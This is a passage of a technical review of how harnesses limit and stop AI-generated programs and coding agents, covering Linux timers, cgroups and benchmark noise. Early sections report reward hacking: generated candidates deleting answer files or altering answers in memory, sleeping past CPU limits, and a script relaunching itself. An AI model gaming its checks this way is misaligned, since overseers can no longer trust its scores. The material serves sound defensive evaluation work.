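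The memory use depended on how the opponents stored the board. If a program stores every square in a grid, a move a million squares away both horizontally and vertically requires 10¹² squares, or a terabyte at one byte each. A program that stores only the occupied squares needs just one more entry for the same move. The scoring rule counted an opponent's crash as a win, so it rewarded the network for causing crashes.

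The same collection includes a case involving GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by evolving changes to them. In one project with a limit on CPU use, GenProg produced programs that slept forever. Sleeping programs use almost no CPU time, so they never reached the limit, like the programs waiting for input described earlier.

In another GenProg experiment, the harness scored programs by comparing their output with correct answers in text files. One candidate deleted the files when it ran. The test gave a perfect score when a file was missing, so every other candidate then got one too. Something similar happened in FunSearch, the Google DeepMind system described earlier. Alex Novikov, one of its developers, told Dharna and colleagues that a generated program had found the correct answer in the computer's memory and altered it to make the task easier. In both cases, the candidates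 needed to run without permission to change the data used to score them, since limits on time and memory would not have stopped them.

An attempt to save computing time can change which candidates are selected. One simulator of soft robots took longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells, on the assumption that small bodies were more stable. The robots evolved to have only a few cells. The long steps let them sink into the ground between calculations, and the simulator's correction pushed them back up, adding energy that made them vibrate across the floor. The researchers had to raise the minimum body size and adjust how the simulator chose its time steps.

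### What incident reports leave out

One reliable report can establish that a failure is possible and, if it is detailed enough, explain how it happens, but it isn't enough to estimate how often the failure will occur in another system. In the 2024 paper, the system produced 352 ideas that it judged to be new across two of the three research areas. If the relaunch occurred exactly once in those 352, the observed rate would be 0.3%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.01% to 1.6%. However, the screenshots don't match the released logs, so the relaunch may have happened during earlier development, in which case 352 is the wrong total to divide by.

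After a preliminary run, researchers capped the storage of the vulnerability-testing agent mentioned earlier, so their main results can't show how often it would have filled its disk without the cap.

Published incidents are also unusual ones. Dharna and colleagues looked for surprising behaviour, and 16 of their 26 anecdotes are new accounts from the scientists involved. The collection is useful for finding kinds of failure a designer might not think of, but people are more likely to remember and submit strange stories than ordinary ones. A program that fails to increment a counter and stops after 10 seconds has almost no chance of being included, even if it is far more common than a script that relaunches itself.

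Retellings can make incidents sound more dramatic. The Stack wrote that The AI Scientist had "rebooted systems", but the paper it was reporting on described a script that started new copies of itself. A harness's complete logs are much more useful than anecdotes for estimating how often incidents happen, because they also include the runs in which nothing went wrong.

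## How limits work and how a runaway program is stopped

Most limits cap a single resource, so a harness needs several. For example, a two-hour time limit doesn't stop an experiment from filling the disk in its first hour. Most harnesses run on Linux, where the kernel, the core of the operating system, tracks most resource use and enforces most limits.

### Timers

The simplest time limit is a timer inside the candidate's own process. Before running the candidate, the harness tells the kernel to send an alarm signal after, say, 10 seconds. A signal is a notification that interrupts a process. The alarm ends the process by default, but Python harnesses usually install a function that raises an error when the alarm arrives, so they can record a timeout and move on. An alarm set in wall-clock time also interrupts programs that sleep or wait for input.

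Candidate programs can keep running past this timer by accident. Generated Python often wraps the body of a loop in code that catches every error and tries again. If the alarm goes off there, the program handles the timeout like any other error, and the loop continues with no timer left. Python also delays the error until the current instruction finishes, which can take minutes if the program is using a numerical library to invert a huge matrix. A new process doesn't inherit its parent's timers, so when a script relaunches itself, as one did in The AI Scientist, each copy starts without one.

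A candidate cannot catch or delay a timer that runs in a separate parent process. The harness starts the candidate, waits for up to 10 seconds and kills it if it is still running. It should time the wait with a clock that moves forward at a steady rate. The ordinary system clock can jump when the machine corrects its time, and a one-minute correction forward would make every running candidate appear to have timed out.

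The harness can still hang after the candidate program is killed. It usually reads the candidate's output through a pipe, which stays open as long as any process has the other end open. If the candidate started a child process, the child may survive and keep the pipe open, and a harness that reads until the end of the output will keep waiting. Python's standard function for running a command with a time limit could hang this way until a fix in 2019.

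### Limits on a single process

Linux can also limit a process through the setrlimit system call or the shell's ulimit command. The Linux man-pages' *getrlimit(2)* describes a soft and a hard value for each limit. The kernel enforces the soft value, which an ordinary process can raise only as far as the hard value. The process can lower the hard value but can't raise it again. A harness therefore sets both values in the new process just before the candidate starts.

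The CPU-time limit is set in whole seconds. With a soft limit of 10 and a hard limit of 12, the kernel sends the process a signal after 10 seconds of CPU time. If the program doesn't catch the signal, it ends. If the program catches the signal, the kernel sends it again every second and kills the process at 12. The limit applies to the combined CPU time of all the process's threads, so a program that keeps eight cores busy reaches the soft limit after 1.25 seconds of real time.

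A CPU limit did not stop the GenProg programs that slept forever, and it can also fail to stop a chain of short-lived processes. A child process inherits its parent's limit, but its count of CPU time starts at zero. Under a 10-second limit, a program that uses 9 seconds of CPU time, starts a copy of itself and exits can continue forever. According to the manual page, Linux also returns no error when an attempt to set the CPU limit fails, so a well-designed harness reads the value back to confirm that it was set.

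The usual per-process memory limit caps the address space, which is all the memory a process has reserved, including parts it has never used. A request that would exceed the limit fails at once. If a candidate under a 4 GB limit tries to create the 80 GB table from the first section, Python raises a memory error before the table takes up any physical memory, and the harness gets a clear message to log.

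The same rule can stop harmless programs. Linux assigns physical memory to a page (a small block of address space) only when a program first writes to it, so Java's virtual machine and the libraries for graphics processors can reserve much more address space than they use. A candidate that needs 1 GB may therefore fail under a limit of 4 GB. The interface also lists a limit on memory held in RAM, but according to the Linux man-pages, that limit had an effect only in early versions of Linux 2.4.

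A per-process memory limit doesn't cap a program's total memory use, because each child process gets the full allowance. A generated program with a 2 GB limit that starts 20 workers can use 40 GB without any process exceeding its limit. The file-size limit has a similar gap because it applies to each file separately. With a cap of 20 GB per file, a script can still save a hundred 14 GB checkpoints and take up 1.4 TB.

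One of these limits does count several processes together, by capping the total number of processes and threads that belong to a user. Once the user reaches the cap, any attempt to start another fails. If 32 evaluators run under one account with a limit of 200, a fork bomb in one of them uses up the whole limit, and the other 31 can't start new processes either. The kernel doesn't enforce this limit for the root account, which many containers use to run their programs.

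### Limits on a group of processes

A control group, or cgroup, counts the resources used by a set of processes together. According to *Control Group v2* (Heo, 2015), the kernel's documentation for the current version of cgroups, every new process starts in its parent's group and stays there even if the parent dies. To move to another group, it needs permission to write to the files that control the groups, and a harness can withhold that permission. Each group is a directory, and the harness sets a limit by writing a number to one of its files.

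| File | What it counts | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| memory.max | Memory of all processes in the group, including cached files and some kernel data | The kernel tries to free memory, then kills a process in the group |
| memory.high | The same memory | The kernel slows the group down and tries to reclaim memory, but kills nothing |
| cpu.max | CPU time within a short period, by default 0.1 seconds | The group waits for the next period |
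| pids.max | Processes and threads | New ones fail to start |
| io.max | Bytes or operations per second on a storage device | Reads and writes wait |

With memory.max set to 4 GB, the 20 workers in the group can use up to 4 GB in total. The kernel counts pages that the programs have used, so large unused reservations don't count toward the limit. It also counts files on a memory-backed file system, which keep counting toward the limit until someone deletes them.

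An out-of-memory kill inside the group does not affect other candidates, but by default it may end only one process. If that process is a worker and its parent replaces every worker that dies, the kills can repeat until the candidate's time runs out. The memory.oom.group setting makes the kernel kill the whole group together. Swap space, the part of the disk that Linux uses as slow extra memory, has a separate limit, which is off by default. A group that reaches 4 GB can therefore start using swap and slow down instead of stopping, unless the harness also sets memory.swap.max to zero.

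Memory limits are harder to set for agents because their memory use jumps when they run a tool. Zheng and colleagues calculate that a fixed limit set at an agent's peak use leaves more than 90% of the allocated memory unused, while one set at its average use causes processes to be killed during the jumps.

The CPU limit caps how fast a control group can use CPU time. If cpu.max allows 200,000 microseconds of CPU time in every 100,000 microseconds of real time, the group gets the equivalent of two cores, and an infinite loop can run within that limit forever. Control groups have no cap on total CPU time, but they do record it, so the harness can check the total regularly and kill the group when it gets too high. With eight busy cores and a check every 0.1 seconds, the group can overshoot by up to 0.8 seconds of CPU time.

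A low CPU cap can also cause timeouts. A program that needs 8 seconds of CPU time and divides its work evenly among four threads finishes in 2 seconds on four cores. With half a core it needs 16 seconds, so a 10-second wall-clock limit would stop it.

Heo cites fork bombs as the reason processes need their own limit, since a fork bomb is likely to use up the available process numbers before it reaches a memory limit. With pids.max at 64, a program that doubles every round doubles six times and then cannot start more copies. The 64 existing copies are still running, however, and if the code ignores the error, they keep trying to fork and use as much CPU time as the group allows.

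### Disk space

The io.max limit controls how fast a group writes, but not the total amount it can write. If it slows the error-logging loop described earlier from 100 MB to 10 MB a second, the loop can still write 720 GB, but takes 20 hours instead of two.

A disk quota caps total disk use. Linux file systems can set quotas for a user or a group of users, and some can set one for a directory and everything below it. A quota can limit both the space used and the number of files. The limit on files matters because a million empty files can exhaust a file system's supply of file entries while taking up almost no space. Most quota systems have a soft limit, which users may exceed for a grace period, often a week, and a hard limit, at which writing fails immediately. A candidate program that runs for 10 seconds needs a hard limit because it would finish within the grace period.

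If all candidates run under one account, a user quota has the same flaw as the per-user process limit, because one candidate can use up the whole quota. A quota on each candidate's working directory avoids this, but doesn't count files the program writes elsewhere, such as in a shared temporary directory. Another option is to give each candidate a small file system of fixed size and delete it afterwards. In each case, a program that reaches the limit only gets an error. A script that catches the error and keeps trying to save will run until a time limit stops it.

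### Ending every process

Linux has two main signals for stopping a process. SIGTERM is a request to exit, and a program can respond to it by saving its work or can ignore it. SIGKILL ends the process without running any more of its code, and no program can catch or block it. Software that manages long-running services usually sends SIGTERM, waits a few seconds and then sends SIGKILL. Docker, a widely used program for running containers, waits 10 seconds by default.

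A harness can send SIGKILL immediately to a candidate program it is about to discard, but it may be better to give a long experiment a few seconds to write out its last results first. Even SIGKILL can take effect late, because a process waiting inside the kernel for an unresponsive network disk may not end until the wait is over.

Sending either signal to one process leaves its children running. If a candidate has started 15 workers and the harness kills only the candidate, the workers can keep 15 cores busy. The kernel gives these orphans a new parent, normally process number 1, so the harness can no longer find them by looking for the candidate's children. The candidate itself becomes an orphan if the harness starts it through a shell and then kills only the shell.

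The harness can stop the candidate's child processes too if it starts the candidate in a new process group. A child normally belongs to its parent's group, and Linux can send a signal to every process in a group at once. But any process can move itself to a new group, and ordinary software often does. For example, a program that starts a background service usually puts it in its own group so that it keeps running after the program exits.

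The harness could instead list all the candidate's descendants and kill them one by one, but the list may be out of date before it is finished. If a fork bomb doubles every 10 milliseconds and the harness takes 10 milliseconds to make the list, about half of the processes will be missing from it. A cap on the number of processes doesn't solve this problem, because whenever the harness kills one of the 64 copies, another can fork to replace it.

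The kernel can avoid this race because it tracks which processes belong to a control group. A harness can write 1 to the group's cgroup.freeze file, wait until every process has stopped, and then send each one SIGKILL. Since Linux 5.14, released in 2021, it can kill the group in one step by writing 1 to cgroup.kill. The kernel then kills every process in the group and in any groups below it, including processes started during the killing.

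When a process ends, the kernel keeps its entry in the process table until the parent process collects its exit status, which records how it ended. Until then the process is a zombie. It uses no CPU time and almost no memory, but it occupies a process number, and no signal can remove it because it has already ended. Li and colleagues ran 1,024 programs per training step. At that rate, if each program left one zombie, 32 steps would produce 32,768 zombies, enough to fill the process table under the traditional Linux limit.

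On an ordinary Linux system, process number 1 reaps the orphans it adopts. A container usually has its own process numbering, and its first process must reap the orphans there. If that process is a Python script that only starts candidates and waits for them, nothing reaps the orphans, and zombies accumulate for as long as the container runs. The usual remedy is to start a tiny program first that only passes on signals and reaps children. This also helps with SIGTERM, which has no effect on a container's first process unless that process has a handler for it. SIGKILL from outside the container does work, and when the first process dies, the kernel kills all the others in the container.

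### Stopping a fork bomb

Suppose the candidate is a C program that forks in an endless loop and ignores errors. A harness could handle it as follows.

1. The harness creates a new control group with limits of 64 processes, 4 GB of memory, no swap and two cores. It also creates a working directory with a quota of 1 GB.
2. It starts a small launcher inside the group. The launcher sets the per-process limits and replaces itself with the candidate. The harness stays outside the group and starts a 10-second wall-clock timer.
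3. The candidate doubles six times and reaches 64 processes, which takes 0.06 seconds if each round takes 10 milliseconds. All further forks fail. The copies keep trying, but they share two cores, and the harness can still start processes of its own.
4. When the timer runs out, the harness writes 1 to cgroup.kill. It could also do this earlier, because a counter in the group records every time the candidate reaches the process limit.
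5. The harness waits until the kernel reports that the group contains no live processes.
6. It collects the exit status of the process it started, while process number 1 reaps the orphans.
7. It reads the group's counters, which show that the candidate reached its process limit, and saves them with the result. Then it deletes the group and the working directory.

The counters are useful because a kill looks much the same from outside whatever the reason. Another counter records out-of-memory kills, so when memory exhaustion was the cause, the harness can log "out of memory" instead of a crash or a timeout.

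### Errors in simpler tools

Simple tools often misreport CPU time when a program starts child processes. Linux adds a child's CPU time to its parent's total only after the child has ended and the parent has collected its exit status. If a program uses 1 second itself, starts a helper that uses 30, and exits without waiting for the helper, the tool may report only 1 second. Tools that check memory at intervals can miss a short peak. If they add up the memory of several processes, they also count shared pages more than once.

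People who compare programs for checking software have studied these errors because a wrong measurement can change the winner of a competition. Wendler, Beyer and Löwe (2026) write in *Reliable Benchmarking* that differences in hardware, differences between tools and parallel runs make measurement difficult even for programs that need no network or user input. They developed the measuring tool BenchExec, which runs each program in its own control group. BenchExec enforces the limits in the software verification contest that supplied the test programs for Sultan and colleagues. In 2017 the limits were 15 minutes of CPU time and 15 GB of memory.

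The developers also reviewed other benchmarking tools in June 2017 and found none that met all their requirements. Several enforced limits with ulimit or by checking usage at intervals, so a program with many child processes could exceed them. Another ran every program in a fresh virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, and each machine took about 40 seconds to start. That would have added about 190 days of computing time over the contest's 400,000 runs, while control groups add almost none.

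Even good limits don't prevent errors caused by the hardware. The developers ran a verification program on 4,011 C programs, limiting each run to one core, 4 GB of memory and 900 seconds of CPU time, and added up the CPU time for the 2,414 programs it solved. The machine had two processors with eight physical cores each.

| Change in the set-up | Total CPU time before | Total CPU time after | Increase |
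|---|---|---|---|
| Two runs share one physical core instead of having one each | 16 hours | 25 hours | 53% |
| Eight runs at once on one processor instead of one | 16 hours | 20 hours | 22% |
| The same, with automatic speed adjustment switched on | 13 hours | 18 hours | 39% |
| Sixteen runs on both processors instead of eight on one | 20 hours | 22 hours | 14% |
| Each run uses memory attached to the other processor | 23 hours | 24 hours | 6.8% |

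CPU time rose although the programs and inputs stayed the same, because it includes time a core spends waiting for memory or sharing its circuits. A CPU-time limit therefore only partly protects against interference from other programs on the machine. If a program needs 7 seconds on a core of its own and slows down by 53% on a shared one, it takes 10.7 seconds and exceeds a 10-second limit. The developers could not explain the 14% increase from using both processors, and it didn't appear on two other machines, so these percentages don't reliably predict slowdowns on other hardware. They are still a good reason to give each run fixed cores and to leave a wide margin between the slowest acceptable program and the limit.

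### Counting work instead of seconds

Some systems avoid timing errors by limiting the amount of work a program does. Programmers can translate code from many languages into WebAssembly, a compact instruction format. Some software that runs WebAssembly can give a program a fixed amount of "fuel". In Wasmtime, a widely used example, most instructions use one unit, and the program stops when the fuel runs out. The same program with the same input stops at the same point, however fast or busy the machine is.

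Ethereum, a blockchain that runs small programs, needs a limit that stops a program at the same point on every computer. Thousands of computers run each program and must agree on the result. If the limit were in seconds, slow computers would stop programs that fast ones finish. Ethereum therefore charges "gas" for each operation, such as 3 units for an addition and 5 for a multiplication. If a program runs out, the network undoes its changes but still charges the sender for the gas.

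Lean, a language in which a computer checks mathematical proofs, limits how many small memory allocations each command can make. The default limit is 200,000 "heartbeats" of a thousand allocations each, or 200 million allocations. A proof that passes on one computer should therefore pass on another with the same version of Lean, even if it takes three times as long.

The drawback is that a unit of work can take very different amounts of time. Adding up a large table row by row takes about as many instructions as adding it up column by column, but one order can be several times slower because it uses the processor's fast memory poorly. A Lean calculation that allocates little memory can run for a long time on few heartbeats.

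Ethereum's developers have repeatedly had to correct their prices. Reading a stored value originally cost 50 gas. They raised this to 200 in 2016, after attackers had slowed the network down with underpriced operations, and to 800 in 2019. Since 2021, the first read of a value in a transaction has cost 2,100 gas, 42 times the original price. The price of an addition is still 3 gas.

Fuel is also inconvenient for most AI harnesses. Many candidates are Python programs that call compiled libraries or graphics processors, and a fuel counter measures only the code that runs inside WebAssembly. A program that waits for input uses no fuel, so the harness also needs a wall-clock limit. Chambon and colleagues, who train models to write faster programs, note that instruction counts can diverge from the running time they want to improve. Work counts seem most useful for pass-or-fail tests that must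 give the same verdict every time.

### Limits in published systems

The code that OpenAI released in 2021 to evaluate Codex, an early code-writing model, used two timers. By default, a timer inside the process running the generated program raised an error after 3 seconds. The parent process waited one second longer and then killed that process if it was still running, so programs that caught the error and kept running were also stopped. Before running the program, the code also disabled Python functions that start or kill processes, including os.fork and os.system. It could limit memory, but set no limit by default.

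Hugging Face adapted its runner from this code. The approach suited short Python exercises, and disabling os.fork stops the most obvious fork bomb. A program can still start threads without end, but a process limit in a control group would stop that too.

Limits vary widely among later systems, mainly because their candidate programs do different things. When Mistral, a French AI company, trained its 2025 reasoning model Magistral, it limited each test of a generated program to 4 seconds and 300 MB of memory. Time limits in the systems described earlier range from 10 seconds for Code-A1 to four hours for some machine-learning pipelines.

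A single limit can also be a poor fit for different problems within the same training run. Li and colleagues therefore base it on a reference solution known to be correct. If the reference takes t seconds, the limit is

limit = min(30, max(10, 3 × t)) seconds

If the reference solution takes 6 seconds, the time limit for a candidate program is 18 seconds. A correct candidate that needs 17 seconds can then finish, whereas a fixed 10-second limit would stop it. However, a program that hangs also occupies a worker for 18 seconds instead of 10. Problems without a reference solution have a 10-second limit.

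The factor of three applies only when the reference takes between 3.3 and 10 seconds. If the reference takes 0.2 seconds, the minimum of 10 seconds applies, and a candidate can take 50 times as long as the reference. If it takes 12 seconds, the maximum of 30 seconds applies, and a candidate can take only 2.5 times as long. A reference that takes 40 seconds would itself exceed the 30-second maximum.

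For typical programming problems, the rule probably works much like a fixed 10-second limit. In the contest problems that Chambon and colleagues used, the original tests took 0.088 seconds on average, and 99% took no more than 0.463 seconds. Three times that is only 1.4 seconds. If the rule were applied to each test, it would differ from a fixed limit mainly for larger inputs. Chambon and colleagues generated such inputs to compare the speed of programs, and fewer than 5% of those tests took long enough to raise the limit above 10 seconds.

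Chambon and colleagues also tried much tighter limits, to push the model towards fast programs as well as stop runaway ones. One version sets the limit for each test from the running times of human solutions. If the limit is the median, a candidate has to be faster on that test than about half of the human programs. Another version ranks the human solutions by speed across all tests, takes the fastest fraction, and sets the limit for each test to the slowest time in that group. Limits this tight stop many correct programs, and Chambon and colleagues warn that badly chosen ones can leave the model with nothing to learn from.

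## What coding agents use, and how limits change their scores

A harness can base the time limit for a short program on how long a reference solution takes. Limits are harder to set for a coding agent, because it spends minutes reading files, installing software and running tests, and nobody knows in advance which of these it will do. The choice of limits can change an agent's benchmark score by several percentage points.

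### Memory use without limits

In their February 2026 study, Zheng and colleagues had the agent program Claude Code work on tasks from real software projects without resource limits, and recorded its memory and CPU use every second. The model GLM-4.7-Flash attempted 111 different tasks and Claude Haiku 4.5 attempted 33 of the same ones, which the study counts as 144 tasks. A typical run took 5 to 11 minutes.

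The agent software itself used about 185 MB of memory throughout, and nearly all the variation came from the commands it started. Running tests or installing packages raised memory use to between 500 MB and 2 GB for a second or two. Commands differed greatly in memory use even when the agent ran them through the same tool. Git operations added an average of 13.5 MB, while the heaviest 5% of Haiku's test runs each added more than 518 MB.

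The most extreme task involved pydicom, a library for medical images. Memory use peaked at 4,060 MB, 15.4 times the average of 264 MB. The true peak may have been higher, since the measurements were a second apart.

Suppose an operator must choose a fixed memory limit for that task. At 4,060 MB, a machine with 128 GB has room for only 31 containers, and most of their memory sits unused. At 264 MB, it has room for more than 480, but the agent software takes 185 MB of each container's memory, which leaves 79 MB for commands. The agent could read and edit files, then run out of memory when it ran the tests. Memory use peaked about 65% of the way through a run on average, so killing the run at that point destroys most of the work.

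Restarting is also slow. Starting the container and the agent took 31% to 48% of the total time, and a new attempt may go differently. Zheng and colleagues ran one task three times and got three different solutions, after 402, 222 and 259 seconds. Three runs of a single task are too few to measure how much agents vary in general, but they show that basing a limit on one successful run is risky. The number of exchanges with the model didn't help to predict peak memory either.

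Agents also tend to rerun the same tests while they fix a problem. In 136 of the 144 runs, the agent ran the same test command at least three times in a row, and one agent did so 56 times. Some memory stayed in use after each repeat, up to 502 MB in the worst case. Suppose a test run needs 518 MB on top of the agent's 185 MB, and each run leaves 80 MB in use. The total would reach 703 MB on the first run and 1,023 MB on the fifth, so a 1,000 MB limit would allow the first four runs but stop the agent on the fifth.

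Because the bursts are short, agents can share memory more safely than these figures suggest. Zheng and colleagues found that demand was near its peak less than 2% of the time. If 64 agents each need 4,060 MB for 2% of the time and 185 MB otherwise, reserving peak memory for all of them takes 260 GB. Reserving enough for ten to burst at once takes about 51 GB, and if the bursts are independent, more than ten agents would almost never burst together. In practice the bursts may not be independent, because agents that start similar tasks together could all reach the testing stage at about the same time.

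### A separate limit for each command

Zheng and colleagues propose a controller, also called AgentCgroup, that puts each command in its own control group inside the agent's group. The system can then restrain a test run without affecting the agent software or its record of the task. A monitoring program outside the kernel takes tens of milliseconds to respond to a memory shortage, which can be too slow, so the controller runs small programs inside the kernel instead. When memory runs short, the controller first slows low-priority commands and then freezes them.

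The agent can also declare before a command whether it expects to need a lot of memory or only a little. If the command fails for lack of memory, the controller adds a message to the error output with the peak memory use and a suggestion to try something smaller. The agent could then, for example, run one test file instead of the whole suite.

The published test is very preliminary. Zheng and colleagues replayed three recordings of memory use, rather than running live agents, at 50 times the original speed on a four-core machine. The recordings needed about 1,233 MB in total, but only 1,100 MB was available. The kernel killed one of the three processes without the controller, whereas all three finished with it, and the high-priority one took 2.8% longer. In a second test with 1,300 MB, the controller cut the 95th-percentile delay for the high-priority process's memory requests from 71 to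 50 milliseconds.

Recorded runs don't show how agents would respond to an error message, including whether they would declare their needs accurately or scale down after a warning. Freezing a command is also difficult because the command keeps most of its memory and the time still counts toward any wall-clock limit on the task. Still, a limit on each command seems to fit these measurements better than one limit on the whole container, since nearly all the bursts come from commands.

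### When memory is not the main constraint

In Zheng and colleagues' study, average CPU use was only 13% of one core with Haiku and 8% with GLM, and they concluded that memory determines how many agents can share a machine. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Not All AI Agents Are Equal*, found different constraints. They tested agents on seven benchmarks, three of them for coding, and then ran many requests at once, whereas Zheng and colleagues had only estimated the effect of sharing a machine from separate runs.

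The coding tasks used far less memory here, with average peaks of 9 to 156 MB across the three benchmarks, two to four times the average use. Part of the gap arises because the earlier figures include the agent software and its 185 MB, while Choi and colleagues counted only the containers in which commands ran. The earlier 4,060 MB peak came from one unusual task, whereas Choi and colleagues' figures are averages over whole benchmarks. Two of the three benchmarks consist mostly of small, self-contained programs, which need less memory than the test suite of a large project.

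When Choi and colleagues raised the rate of new requests from one every two seconds to six a second, the coding benchmarks ran into different limits. On SWE-bench, where agents repair real software projects, the commands used all 24 processor cores at two requests a second, and at six a second the average task took 2.4 times as long as at the lowest rate. Tasks from BigCodeBench, which asks for short Python functions, took 6.4 times as long, mainly because the disk was already writing about 200 MB a second at the lowest rate, close to its maximum of 207. APPS, a set of programming puzzles, did not slow down noticeably.

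These slowdowns can push runs past a time limit. Choi and colleagues replayed recorded answers from the model, so the agents issued the same commands at every rate and only the crowding on the machine changed. A limit of twice the usual running time would have stopped many of the BigCodeBench runs. The model's response time also counts toward the limit. With eight cores, tripling the response time made SWE-bench tasks take 2.6 times as long. Whether a run finishes within a wall-clock limit therefore depends partly on how busy the machine and the model provider are.

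One way to relieve a crowded processor is to let only as many commands run at once as there are cores. This made one question-answering benchmark run 3.2 times as fast, because its searches had been competing for the CPU. But it made SWE-bench tasks take 2.8 times as long, because commands spent more time waiting in the queue than they saved by having a core to themselves.

### Asking hosted interpreters for heavy work

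The agents in both studies used a lot of memory or CPU time only as a side effect of useful work. *Running in CIRCLE?* (Chua, 2025) tested what happens when users ask for work that strains the CPU, memory or disk. Its benchmark, CIRCLE, has 1,260 such prompts for hosted code interpreters, services in which a model writes a program and the provider runs it on its own machines.

Sixty prompts make the request directly. One is for a program that repeatedly encodes and decodes a large random array for 90 to 150 seconds. The other 1,200 prompts combine each of 60 further requests with each of 20 introductions that give an innocent reason, such as adjusting how a company's test servers scale up. Another model, GPT-4.1, sorted the results into categories. The last column here combines safer alternatives, requests for clarification and code that did not do the task.

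| Model | Refused | Completed | Timed out | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.6% | 16.4% | 28.3% | 53.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | 4.0% | 20.3% | 53.0% | 22.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 4.8% | 19.8% | 65.1% | 10.4% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 1.0% | 40.5% | 20.9% | 37.7% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 1.6% | 38.2% | 14.8% | 45.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.5% | 43.7% | 17.0% | 38.9% |
| o4-mini | 7.1% | 70.2% | 12.2% | 10.5% |

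Chua treats the low refusal rates and frequent completions as serious weaknesses, but it isn't clear that the models should have refused more often. Chua kept the requests within the usual limits of hosted interpreters, such as 1 to 2 GB of memory. In one published example, the model was asked for the largest array that fits comfortably under 2 GB and created one of 1.9 GB. That is a heavy request, but completing it shows only that the interpreter had enough memory.

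Timeouts are just as ambiguous. Google documented a 30-second limit for its interpreter, while Chua found no documented limit for OpenAI's. A program that must run for at least 90 seconds cannot finish under a 30-second limit, whichever model wrote it. The higher timeout rates of the Gemini models may therefore mean that Google's limit worked. The paper gives its evaluation limit as five minutes in one place and three in another, so it is unclear how a program that ran for four minutes would have been classified.

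Finding out whether these prompts can do damage would require measuring whether they slow down or crash other users' programs, which only the providers can easily do. CIRCLE also can't show how often ordinary requests lead to runaway programs, because every prompt asks for heavy resource use. Its 1,200 indirect prompts repeat the same 60 requests, so they provide much less independent evidence than 1,200 different requests would. Newer models have replaced all seven that were tested, which date from 2025 or earlier. The results are best read as a record of how much hosted interpreters differed in their responses to the same heavy requests in mid-2025.

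### Anthropic's experiment with resource limits

A more direct way to study limits is to change them and nothing else. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did this with Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out through a command line. The benchmark recommends how much memory and CPU to provide for each task. *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores did not match the official leaderboard and that up to 6% of tasks were failing because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability to solve the task.

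The cause was that the two systems enforced the same numbers differently. Software that runs containers usually has one setting for the memory it guarantees and another for the level at which it kills the container. Anthropic had set both to the recommended amount, so even a brief spike above it killed the container. The official leaderboard used a service that let containers exceed their allocation temporarily.

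Anthropic then ran the same Claude model on the same tasks under six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts to no cap. Infrastructure errors fell with each looser setting, from 5.8% under strict enforcement to 2.1% at three times the recommended amounts and 0.5% with no cap. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher without a cap than under strict enforcement. If the limits had no effect, a difference that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

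Most of that gain came above the threefold setting. Between strict enforcement and three times the recommended amounts, errors fell by 3.7 points, but success rose by about 2 points at most, which was within the noise. Anthropic found that most of the agents whose containers crashed under strict limits were not on the way to a correct solution. With more memory, they finished their attempts but still failed the tasks. Raising the limits this far therefore seems to fix a fault in the test setup without making the tasks much easier.

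Above three times the recommended amounts, success rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6. Even if every agent saved from a crash had solved its task, that would explain less than half of the gain, so the rest must come from runs that had not ended in an infrastructure error. Anthropic attributes this to agents using methods that were impractical with fewer resources, such as installing large packages or running test suites that need a lot of memory. Limits this high therefore change what the benchmark measures.

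In the task *bn-fit-modify*, for example, the agent has to fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on one another. Some models start by installing large Python packages for data analysis. This works with a generous memory limit, but with a tight one the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any code for the task. Other models default to writing the necessary mathematics themselves with Python's standard library. Which of these defaults leads to a pass therefore depends on the memory limit.

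The threefold boundary is approximate. Score changes below it were within the noise, which does not rule out a small real gain, so some tasks may have become easier there too. The boundary also depends on how generous the recommended amounts were. Anthropic saw an effect in the same direction with its other models but did not rigorously test other companies' models.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench. Anthropic gave agents up to five times the baseline memory on 227 problems, with ten attempts at each. Scores rose steadily with memory but ended only 1.54 percentage points higher, which would be about 35 more successes in 2,270 attempts. One would expect a smaller gain because these tasks need less memory. Anthropic recommends scepticism about leaderboard gaps of less than 3 percentage points unless the entrants used matching, documented settings.

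Agents' scores vary even with identical settings. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each of their agent configurations ten times on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst runs of a single configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. A team that compares two memory limits with one run each could therefore see a 6-point difference that memory didn't cause, or miss a real one. Averaging repeated runs reduces this randomness, but it doesn't correct for a limit that is too tight in every run.

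### How Terminal-Bench changed its limits

The Terminal-Bench team at first concentrated on making limits equal. In September 2025, they found that a submission that seemed to qualify for first place on the leaderboard had changed the time limits. They ruled that this was not allowed, though they believed the entrants had acted in good faith. They compared an agent with extra time to a student with extra time in an exam.

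Equal limits can still be too low. Terminal-Bench 2.1, released in May 2026, corrected 28 of the 89 tasks. According to Terminal-Bench (2026), eight of the tasks had resource limits too low for at least one valid approach to finish consistently. In some cases, that approach may have been the benchmark's own reference solution.

*Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, compared 19 agents on the two versions. Scores rose by up to 12 points, but the order of the agents hardly changed (the rank correlation was 0.958, where 1 would mean an identical order). This is reassuring for broad comparisons, though two close competitors could still change places. The corrections also covered faulty instructions and outdated software, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of limits.

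The problem returned with a new and harder set of tasks in version 3.0, released in July 2026. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* (2026), by a researcher who reviews tasks for the benchmark, reports that agents were failing some tasks because the budget was too small for the work. For version 4.0, released in August, the developers used Anthropic's method of running the tasks with far more time, memory and CPU than necessary, then choosing settings that did not affect the final scores. Every task now has an 8-hour time limit. The Terminal-Bench team reports that leading models rarely or never reach it, and that most of the remaining errors are refusals or answers that exceed the model's maximum length.

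Six models have published scores on both versions with the same agent software:

| Model | Version 3.0 | Version 4.0 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 33.8% | 44.5% | +10.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.4% | 37.3% | +2.9 |
| Opus 4.8 | 21.1% | 23.6% | +2.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 20.8% | 21.5% | +0.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 14.3% | 17.3% | +3.0 |
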